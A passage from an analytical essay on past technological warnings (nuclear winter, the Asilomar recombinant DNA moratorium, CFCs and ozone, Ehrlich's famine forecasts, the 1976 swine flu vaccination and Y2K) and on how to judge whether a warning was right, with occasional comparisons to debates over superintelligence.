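| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | Land falls to between −15 and −25 °C in many of the large wars they modelled |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Large war between the superpowers | Northern land cools by roughly 10 to 15 °C in summer |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities | The world cools by about 1 °C on average |
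| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | The main American and Russian arsenals | The world cools by more than 5 °C on average, and some farming regions by 20 °C or more in summer |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the first gives a temperature while the others give a change in temperature, and a global average includes the oceans, which cool slowly. But even a smaller drop can be disastrous, since a few degrees of sudden cooling can ruin a harvest.

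Part of the theory was tested in 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. The sky near the fires turned black and temperatures over the Persian Gulf dropped by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out, and South Asia was spared. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes. The failure did not refute nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate wells burn differently from a city in a firestorm, but it showed that the theory's leading advocate had been too confident about how high smoke would rise.

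That height is still in dispute. The amount of soot that matters is approximately

soot = area burned × fuel per area × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel × share reaching the stratosphere.

If each of the five factors could be double or half the best guess, the final answer could be off by a factor of up to 32 in either direction. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but the range still includes both a famine and a mild cooling. In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an expert committee that did no modelling of its own similarly found that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and that fires and human behaviour are among the least understood steps.

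The committee also criticised the scenarios used in earlier studies. Many assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee's own largest scenario had 2,000 warheads. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies advised researchers to focus on the range of possible outcomes instead of extreme cases.

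Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists have mostly divided by employer over how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have found severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have found less cooling or stressed the uncertainty. In the 1980s Edward Teller, who worked at one of these laboratories, called Carl Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller argued that nobody could know how much the climate would cool, though he did not directly deny that it might.

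Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories have a stake in whether nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. Sagan had argued that even a country whose first strike destroyed the enemy's missiles would then starve in the cold, an idea that later researchers called "self-assured destruction". If he was right, a first strike is useless, and so are some of the weapons meant for it. The scientists who warn of nuclear winter also have aims. Robock (2025) hoped that *Earth in Flames*, his new book with Toon, would remind the world of the dangers of keeping nuclear arsenals. The two sides disagree about technical choices that outsiders can examine. In 2018 a Los Alamos team simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot reached the stratosphere. Robock and his colleagues replied that the team had modelled an area with too little fuel to represent a dense Asian city.

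Warnings about nuclear winter left behind fewer institutions than the atomic scientists' movement did. They led mostly to research projects and a United Nations study in 1988. A new United Nations panel should report in 2027. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the models had encouraged him to seek disarmament, but he also faced an economic crisis and an expensive arms race. The historian Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), found little sign that the theory changed American policy.

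In 2022, the Future of Life Institute gave its annual award to several pioneers of nuclear winter theory, including Birks, Turco and Robock. Sagan's reasoning resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's case against racing to superintelligence, since both try to persuade the likely winner that winning would be fatal. But Sagan could work from existing weapons and the known physics of smoke, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence to study. Even with that evidence, his group's first estimate of the cooling was too high.

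### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg decided not to put the DNA into bacteria. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed an easier way of combining genes, which allowed many more laboratories to attempt such experiments.

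In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, enable them to make toxins or insert DNA from animal viruses. They described the danger as potential and cited no cases of illness. They reasoned that a modified gut bacterium might spread from person to person, and nobody had yet measured how likely that was. As far as historians know, researchers complied with the request.

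About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide when recombinant DNA work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, with ordinary laboratory practice for the safest experiments, sealed rooms for riskier ones and a ban on the most dangerous. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a second barrier, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Lawyers helped to focus the discussion by explaining that scientists could be sued if their experiments hurt someone.

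The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and separate standards for the bacteria. In one category of weakened bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA alive outside the laboratory. A spill of a billion cells would leave about ten such survivors:

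1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10.

The NIH could withdraw grants from researchers who broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and stopped some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. A panel of local citizens then studied the matter and recommended allowing the work with extra precautions. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

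The evidence soon became more reassuring. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to survive poorly in the human gut. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. In most tests, no mouse became infected. The NIH began to relax its guidelines that year, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or allowed them with minimal precautions.

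### What Asilomar is a model of

Berg defended the conference in a 2008 essay in *Nature*. He argued that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the problem themselves before anyone was hurt, and that this trust let the field grow without restrictive laws. On this view, the relaxation was also a success, because researchers began cautiously, tested their assumptions and dropped the precautions that proved unnecessary.

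Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. He argued that scientists had frightened the public about an imaginary danger and then spent years under pointless rules. Later evidence mostly supports him about the danger, at least for the common experiments, but nobody had that evidence in 1974. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, a small sacrifice for finding out whether the danger was real. His complaint about the guidelines is stronger, because some remained strict after experts had begun to doubt they were needed.

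Other critics think the scientists considered too few of the risks. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), and Sheila Jasanoff and colleagues, in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), argue that this turned a question for all of society into one of laboratory safety, which biologists could manage themselves. Asilomar therefore gave little guidance on who would own the new organisms or profit from them. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the year after the conference. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

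The organisers could reply that a narrow agenda let them agree in under four days, and that biologists could not have stopped a secret Soviet programme by discussing it. This is a reasonable defence of what they did in 1975, but a weaker one of treating the conference as a model for governing a whole technology.

AI campaigners have borrowed the Asilomar name. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on beneficial AI there, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the principles, and all three now lead companies that compete to build the most advanced systems.

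In 1975 most recombinant DNA research depended on public grants, which the NIH could withhold, and no products were on sale. A biologist who postponed an experiment lost some time and perhaps a discovery. A leading AI company that waits may lose billions of dollars in revenue, and no single funder can make its rivals wait too. The biologists also had a containment standard that they could test by counting surviving bacteria, whereas AI developers have no agreed test of whether a system more capable than its makers would stay under control.

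Wright's and Jasanoff's criticism applies more easily to AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by AI company employees, asked for help with coordinating a slowdown, a problem that AI companies understand well. It did not ask who should own AI or who should decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru have made much the same criticism of the wider campaign.

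## Warnings that came due: ozone, population, swine flu and the year 2000 problem

The forecasts of nuclear winter remain untested, but four other famous warnings can be compared with what happened. Chemists correctly warned that common industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer. A biologist wrongly predicted that population growth would soon starve hundreds of millions of people. American health officials feared that swine flu would become a deadly pandemic in 1976, but it never did. Programmers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether they were right.

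### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which DuPont sold as Freon, cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. Manufacturers liked them because they react with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, argued that this stability was the danger. The gases last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

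Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions that destroy ozone leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. According to the Academy of Achievement's *Mario J. Molina, Ph.D*, Molina had no evidence at that point that any damage had occurred.

DuPont, the largest producer, exploited that gap. Its vice-president Raymond McCarthy told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative", Multinational Monitor (1990) reported. In June 1975 the company promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but it did not specify what would count as reputable. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile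 case study. Smith (1998) found that DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986. But the company also helped to fund research on the question. Maxwell (1997), in *The CFC Ban and DuPont's Regulatory Strategy*, describes an academic research programme that it started through its trade association.

American regulators began to phase out CFCs in aerosols in the mid-1970s, before they had proof of harm. DuPont acknowledged in a position statement that world CFC production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983.

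Meanwhile the forecasts kept changing, largely because chemists kept remeasuring the speed of the reactions. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued at roughly the current rate. The estimates were about 7 percent in 1976, more than 16 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. By then a sceptic could fairly say that the problem was shrinking.

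In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their readings from Halley Bay in Antarctica. Ozone overhead each October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but nobody had forecast this, its worst effect. The models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the extreme cold above Antarctica. These reactions turn chlorine into a form that attacks ozone when the sun returns in spring.

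Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. They acted before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. In those weeks, a NASA aircraft flying into the hole from Chile was finding that ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide (ClO, the product of the first reaction) rose, but the negotiators did not yet have the results.

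In March 1988 NASA reported that ozone above the United States had fallen by 2.3 percent since 1969, and by up to 6.2 percent in winter. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* concluded that Rowland had "turned out to be right", after years in which professional meetings sometimes invited him to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation. Within days of NASA's report, DuPont said that the treaty's 50 percent cut was too weak and called for a total phase-out, but gave no date for stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

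DuPont also had a commercial reason to change sides, because it was better placed than most of its rivals to sell substitutes, and a worldwide rule would force customers to buy them. The company fits Yandle's description of a bootlegger quite well. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), an INSEAD case study for business students, raises the question of why the company had not used its science and ability to innovate in the early 1970s, but the 2.3 percent decline was real whatever the answer.

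Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, and industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. The UN's Ozone Secretariat now says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. In the UN's 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

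The ozone layer could recover later than those dates. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected that little would leak and that this use would decline. Instead, it rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in which researchers estimated that the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years.

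The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty has failed or has nearly finished its job. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. The Antarctic ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around the South Pole. The hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

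We can be confident that Molina and Rowland were right because scientists could measure each step in their argument. The British had recorded ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, so there was a baseline from before the damage. Some sceptics blamed volcanoes, which also emit chlorine. But satellites found fluorine compounds in the stratosphere in amounts that matched the breakdown of CFCs, and volcanoes could not account for them. When CFC production fell, the level of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere declined too, and it is now about a third of the way back to where it was before the hole.

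The estimate of what would have happened without the treaty is less certain because it comes from a model. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA calculated that, if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year, the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The actual worldwide loss peaked at about 5 percent in the early 1990s.

### The famines that didn't come

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Unlike most people who warn of catastrophe, he gave dates and numbers, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The book, which he wrote with his wife, Anne, sold about two million copies and made him a regular guest on television.

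| What Ehrlich expected in 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Famines killed roughly 3 to 4 million people in that decade |
| The world's death rate rises substantially | It fell from about 13 deaths per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to about 10 in the early 1980s |
| India can't feed itself by 1971, if ever | Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and it had large grain reserves by the end of the decade |
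| World population doubles in about 35 years | It doubled in about 43 years, from 3.5 billion to 7 billion |

He was nearly right about population growth but badly wrong about mass starvation. He predicted that hundreds of millions would starve, which means at least 200 million, and even 4 million famine deaths are only 2 percent of that. Several of the famines also had political causes. The worst was in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge drove people out of the cities and took the rice they grew.

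Farmers fed the additional people mainly by planting new varieties of wheat and rice and by using fertiliser and irrigation. The agronomist Norman Borlaug began breeding the new wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tons of his seed in 1966, two years before Ehrlich's book came out. These dates don't support the defence that Ehrlich's alarm prompted the efforts that kept his forecast from coming true. Earlier fears about population did help persuade American foundations to pay for such research, so a more modest version of that defence may be true.

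In their 2009 article *The Population Bomb Revisited*, the Ehrlichs described the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* as stories to help people think about the future, and argued that the book's most serious flaw may have been too much optimism about the environment. Some passages were explicitly scenarios, but the opening prediction of mass starvation was not.

### Population control by force

Governments acted on this mistaken forecast, some of them brutally. During India's state of emergency in 1975–77, officials had quotas of people to sterilise. They withheld wages, licences and food rations from those who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. Doctors performed about 8 million sterilisations in one year. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, later counted 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. China enforced its one-child policy from 1980 to 2015 with heavy fines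 and, in many cases, forced abortion. In 1983, doctors there carried out about 20 million sterilisations.

Ehrlich had defended compulsion, though he had not asked for everything these governments did. In *The Population Bomb* he called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He also thought the United States should have supported an Indian proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". He backed a plan by the brothers William and Paul Paddock to withhold food aid from countries they considered beyond saving, including India.

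The historian Matthew Connelly blames a much larger movement in *Fatal Misconception* (2008). India had started its family planning programme in 1952, with advice or funding from the Ford Foundation, the World Bank and United Nations agencies. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson held back grain shipments to India while pressing its government to change its farming and birth control policies. On China, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008) showed that the missile scientist Song Jian had learned to model population from European researchers, in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the world's resources. Neither Connelly nor Greenhalgh treats Ehrlich's book as the cause.

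It would be unfair to hold Ehrlich responsible for India's sterilisation camps, which Indian politicians chose to set up. But he and other campaigners made compulsion easier to excuse by telling the public that catastrophe was certain and close. The compulsion seems to have been largely unnecessary. Birth rates fell steeply in Thailand, Brazil and the Indian state of Kerala as women gained schooling and access to contraception, without mass forced sterilisation.

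### The bet on five metals

Julian Simon, an American economist, disagreed with Ehrlich. He argued that people who run short of something look for more of it, use less or invent a substitute, so raw materials should become cheaper in the long run. In 1980 Simon offered to bet on it. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, and the three chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

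They took $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980, or $1,000 in all. Ten years later they would price the same quantities again and remove the effect of inflation. If V is the new value in 1980 dollars, then

Ehrlich pays Simon 1,000 − V if V is below 1,000, and

Simon pays Ehrlich V − 1,000 if V is above 1,000.

World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07, because the basket's value had fallen by about 58 percent, to $423.93.

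People who dislike warnings of scarcity have cited the bet ever since, and it showed that Ehrlich's group could be badly wrong on a question they had chosen themselves. But Simon was also lucky with the decade. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski recalculated the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metals were expensive in 1980. A deep recession then cut demand, and 1985 saw the collapse of an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin.

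Metal prices are a strange test of *The Population Bomb*, because the price of tungsten could fall while people starved or rise while everyone was well fed. The famine figures are much better evidence that Ehrlich's forecast failed. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused, saying that he would bet only on direct measures of human welfare. The two sides never agreed on a question that would settle their dispute.

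### Swine flu, 1976

In early February 1976, David Lewis, a 19-year-old army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey, left his sickbed to join a march and died within hours. Laboratories found that he and several other soldiers had a flu virus like those found in pigs. Scientists believed a related virus had caused the 1918 flu, which killed at least 20 million people, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the Fort Dix virus. There were 13 confirmed cases, and blood tests suggested about 230 soldiers had caught the virus, so it could clearly pass from person to person.

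The director of the Center for Disease Control, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating the whole country. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the plan on television, with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin at the White House to support him. The program was then delayed for months, partly because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers and Congress had to take on the liability. Vaccination began on 1 October.

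More than 40 million Americans, about one in five, had the injection. By December doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, among people who had recently had the vaccine. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. Epidemiologists later counted 532 such cases, 32 of them fatal, and estimated that the vaccine had caused slightly less than one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. For 45 million people, that comes to about

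45,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 450 cases.

The swine flu virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The evidence that this was a false alarm is unusually good, because the vaccine can't have prevented an epidemic. Four-fifths of Americans were not vaccinated, and most other countries did not vaccinate their populations, yet none of these countries, including the United States, had an epidemic.

Not everyone who warned about swine flu necessarily made a mistake. In 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist at Harvard, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to find out what had gone wrong. They tried to judge each decision by what officials had known when they made it, which guards against hindsight bias. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), is still the standard account.

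Neustadt and Fineberg faulted Sencer's proposal for combining two decisions, making the vaccine and injecting everyone with it, when only the first was urgent. They did not blame officials for taking the virus seriously or ordering vaccine. Manufacturers needed months to produce it, so officials who waited for a second outbreak might have had nothing to give people. But the government could have stored the vaccine and waited for evidence that the virus was spreading. At a meeting of advisers in March, the public health professor Russell Alexander asked what would justify going further than a stockpile, but nobody pursued the question.

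Officials also heard no probabilities. Individual experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, but the memo that reached the White House referred only to a "strong possibility". Ford and his staff thought it would be politically unacceptable not to act, since no president could explain refusing to protect people from another pandemic like the one in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the specialists had been too confident in a theory with little support, and too eager to make their superiors do the right thing.

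A rough calculation shows why the decision needed a review. Suppose that vaccinating people would save 20,000 lives if a pandemic came. The expected number of lives saved is

probability of a pandemic × 20,000.

At a probability of 10 percent, the expected benefit was 2,000 lives, which easily justifies a vaccine with a small unknown risk. By September the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter without an outbreak of the virus. If the probability had by then fallen to 0.1 percent, the expected benefit was 20 lives, fewer than the deaths later reported among vaccinated people with Guillain-Barré. Nobody could have foreseen that particular risk, but doctors who inject tens of millions of people should expect some rare harm. The plan continued because the officials had never written down what evidence would make them stop.

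In a 2006 article, Sencer and his former colleague Donald Millar defended the programme. They argued that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, but accepted that stockpiling the vaccine might have been better. Fear of another pandemic was a good enough reason for the vaccine, but not enough on its own to justify continuing the programme to the end.

### The year 2000 problem

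Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. A bank might miscalculate interest, or a warehouse might throw out new stock as a century old. The programmer Robert Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but few people listened until 1993, when the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager published *Doomsday 2000* in the magazine *Computerworld*.

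Engineers agreed that the year 2000 fault existed, and programmers could test any system for it by setting the clock forward. They disagreed about what would happen if thousands of systems failed together. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70 percent. Others forecast long power cuts and empty shops, and some families stored food and bought generators.

Most estimates of the worldwide cost of year 2000 repairs fell between $300 billion and $600 billion. The US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent roughly $8.5 billion. These figures are rough because many companies used the deadline as a reason to replace old computers they would soon have replaced anyway.

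On 1 January 2000 the lights stayed on. There were failures, though most of them were small:

- The Pentagon could not process information from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and had reduced service for days afterwards.
- Shops in Britain had trouble with thousands of card machines in the last days of December.
- In Japan, some equipment for monitoring nuclear plants failed shortly after midnight, without affecting safety.
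- A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results over several months. Four of those whom the test had placed at low risk had babies with the condition, and two who learned of the error late had abortions.

The Sheffield case is a reminder that date errors could do serious and quiet damage, long after journalists had lost interest.

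The repairs may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been one to prevent. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that governments had spent far too much. Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent little, and they fared about as well as the United States and Britain. Within the United States, by one estimate, about 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing, but the federal agency that helps such firms received only about 40 calls on the first working day of 2000. If the bug had been as dangerous as the consultants said, the countries and businesses that had prepared least should have suffered more.

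This is the best evidence against the alarm, and it resembles the evidence from the unvaccinated in 1976. But it is weaker, because one company's repair to a program helped everyone who used it, whereas the unvaccinated didn't owe their safety to other people's vaccinations, since the virus never arrived. Italian firms and small American shops ran software from IBM, Microsoft and other large suppliers, which had already corrected much of it. Late starters could also copy other people's tests and skip equipment that had turned out to be safe. And in 2000, Russia's economy depended less on computers than America's did.

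Martyn Thomas, a British computer scientist who worked on the year 2000 repairs, has argued that the problem was real and that the New Year was quiet because of hard work. He can point to the faults that engineers found and fixed in banks, utilities and government departments. These faults are evidence that something would have gone wrong, but they don't show how far the trouble would have spread or how quickly staff would have fixed it. Nobody left a major bank's old programs unrepaired as a test, so there is no comparison group for such systems. The preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention leaves no disaster to see, therefore applies fully to them.

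Repairs to large, custom-built systems probably prevented many expensive failures, while much of the later spending, on small firms and on devices that barely used the date, likely achieved little. The forecasts of social collapse would probably have been wrong even if governments and firms had done much less, since the countries and firms that did little had few serious problems. Estimates of how much money was wasted are guesses.

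| Claim | Date | Action | Outcome | Present verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs will deplete the ozone layer | 1974, for the following decades | Aerosol limits from the 1970s, then a worldwide phase-out under the Montreal Protocol | A hole over Antarctica from the 1980s, about 5 percent less ozone worldwide at the worst, and slow recovery since | Right about the cause, though it missed the hole | Very high. The extent of the disaster avoided is a model's estimate. |
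| Hundreds of millions will starve | 1968, for the 1970s | New crops and family planning, with mass coercion in India and China | Roughly 3 to 4 million famine deaths in the 1970s and a falling death rate | Wrong, and used to excuse serious abuses | Very high on the famines. Moderate on how much blame the campaign deserves. |
| Swine flu may cause a deadly pandemic | February 1976, for the next winter | Vaccination of more than 40 million Americans | No pandemic, and about 450 additional cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome | False alarm. Making the vaccine was reasonable, but committing early to inject everyone was not. | Very high on the false alarm. Fairly high on the decisions. |
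| Computers will fail because of two-digit years | 1993, for 1 January 2000 | Repairs costing an estimated $300–600 billion | Scattered failures, a few of them serious | A real fault with exaggerated consequences | High that the fault was real. Low on how much harm the repairs prevented. |

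## How a warning comes to be judged right or wrong

People usually judge a warning by whether the predicted event happened. That test works for an eclipse, which nobody can prevent. But someone who warns about a technology wants people to act, and if they do, the outcome depends on their response as well as on the danger.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| People heeded the warning | The danger was real, but the response was too weak or too late | Either the response prevented the disaster, or none was coming |
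| People ignored the warning | The danger was real | A false alarm |

If people heed a warning and no disaster follows, supporters can say the response worked, and critics can say there was never anything to prevent. This problem, known as the preparedness paradox, makes it hard to judge the year 2000 computer repairs.

When no disaster follows a warning, the more effective the response was, the less this counts as evidence against the warning. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a disaster will happen without a response. If the response had an 80 percent chance of preventing it, the absence of a disaster lowers that probability to about 44 percent. If the response had only a 10 percent chance of working, the probability falls to about 9 percent. People who disagree about whether a precaution worked will therefore also disagree about whether the danger was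 real.

The paradox arises only when the response could have affected the danger. A family that stores water can't prevent a power cut, so the water isn't the reason if the lights stay on. A reader of *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, a LessWrong post, objected that early action can prevent a disaster, and gave the year 2000 computer repairs as an example. The reply was that the post deliberately left most prevention aside.

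### When a warning is worth acting on

A false alarm isn't necessarily a mistake, since a precaution can be sensible even when the disaster will probably not happen. A simple rule is to act when

p × e × L > C,

where p is the probability of the disaster, e is the share of the loss that the action would prevent, L is the loss and C is the cost of acting. Suppose the action costs 1, the disaster would cost 100 and the action would prevent half of that. Then acting is worthwhile if p is above

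1 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.02,

or 2 percent. If a well-calibrated forecaster puts the probability at 5 percent, the expected benefit is 2.5, and people should act. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 5 percent chance happen about 5 percent of the time.)

Nineteen out of twenty such warnings would come to nothing even if everyone ignored them. Someone who heeds all twenty loses 20 to precautions and 50 in the one disaster, for a total of 70, while someone who ignores them all loses 100. Yet the benefit of caution is hard to see, because nineteen of the precautions look wasted and the other only halved the damage.

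The rule is only as reliable as its inputs, and p may be invented, because nobody can check a p(doom) against past cases. In the example, a guess of 5 percent would justify acting and a guess of 1 percent would not. A huge loss makes this problem worse. If L were a billion instead of 100, the threshold would fall to one in 500 million, and almost any story about extinction would justify acting. Someone who fears that China will build superintelligence first can use the same arithmetic to argue for faster AI development.

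C is also easy to underestimate, because it includes lost freedoms and benefits as well as money. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would require governments to monitor computer chips, and might delay useful medicines. Few campaigners against population growth had counted the harm of the forced sterilisations of the 1970s. The action may even increase the danger. If only the most careful companies obeyed a pause, the careless ones might take the lead. Then e would be negative, and no value of p could justify the pause.

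Repeated alarms may also cost trust. If T is the expected harm from people ignoring later warnings, the rule becomes

p × e × L > C + T.

In the example, acting has a net benefit of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so it stops being worthwhile if T exceeds 1.5.

People can often avoid an all-or-nothing choice by taking a small first step and waiting for better evidence, as American officials could have done in 1976 by storing the swine flu vaccine.

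### Judging when the ending is known

Once people know how an event turned out, they find it hard to remember how uncertain the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in a 1975 paper, later reprinted (Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). He had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. When he told others that the British had won, they put the chance at 57 percent. In further experiments he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism", and psychologists now call it hindsight bias.

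Attempts to repeat his experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But when Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias in 2004, they found a modest average effect.

Outcome bias is a related error that can occur even when people know the probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates rated other people's decisions about medical treatment and gambles. In one case, a surgeon went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students knew everything the surgeon had known, but they rated the same decision as better when the patient survived. The students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings. The first experiment had only 20 participants,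 but Aiyer and colleagues repeated it with 692 and again found the bias (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Both errors distort verdicts on warnings. An official who spends money to prevent a disaster that has a 5 percent chance of happening will usually look foolish, while one who ignores the danger will usually look sensible. If the disaster does happen, people will think the signs were obvious. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about eighteen years ago, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Hindsight bias*, that it would have been far too expensive for American intelligence agencies to follow up every warning that had looked equally serious at the time. The same argument applies to AI. A legislator who ignored a warning that later comes true may have had fifty others on her desk that seemed just as urgent.

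### Does crying wolf cost trust?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore warnings after earlier ones have proved false. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, which are frequent enough to study.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. This fits the cry-wolf effect, although the researchers did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

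In 1996 officials in South Carolina twice urged people to leave the coast ahead of hurricanes that came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), found that these false alarms had little influence on people's decisions about evacuating.

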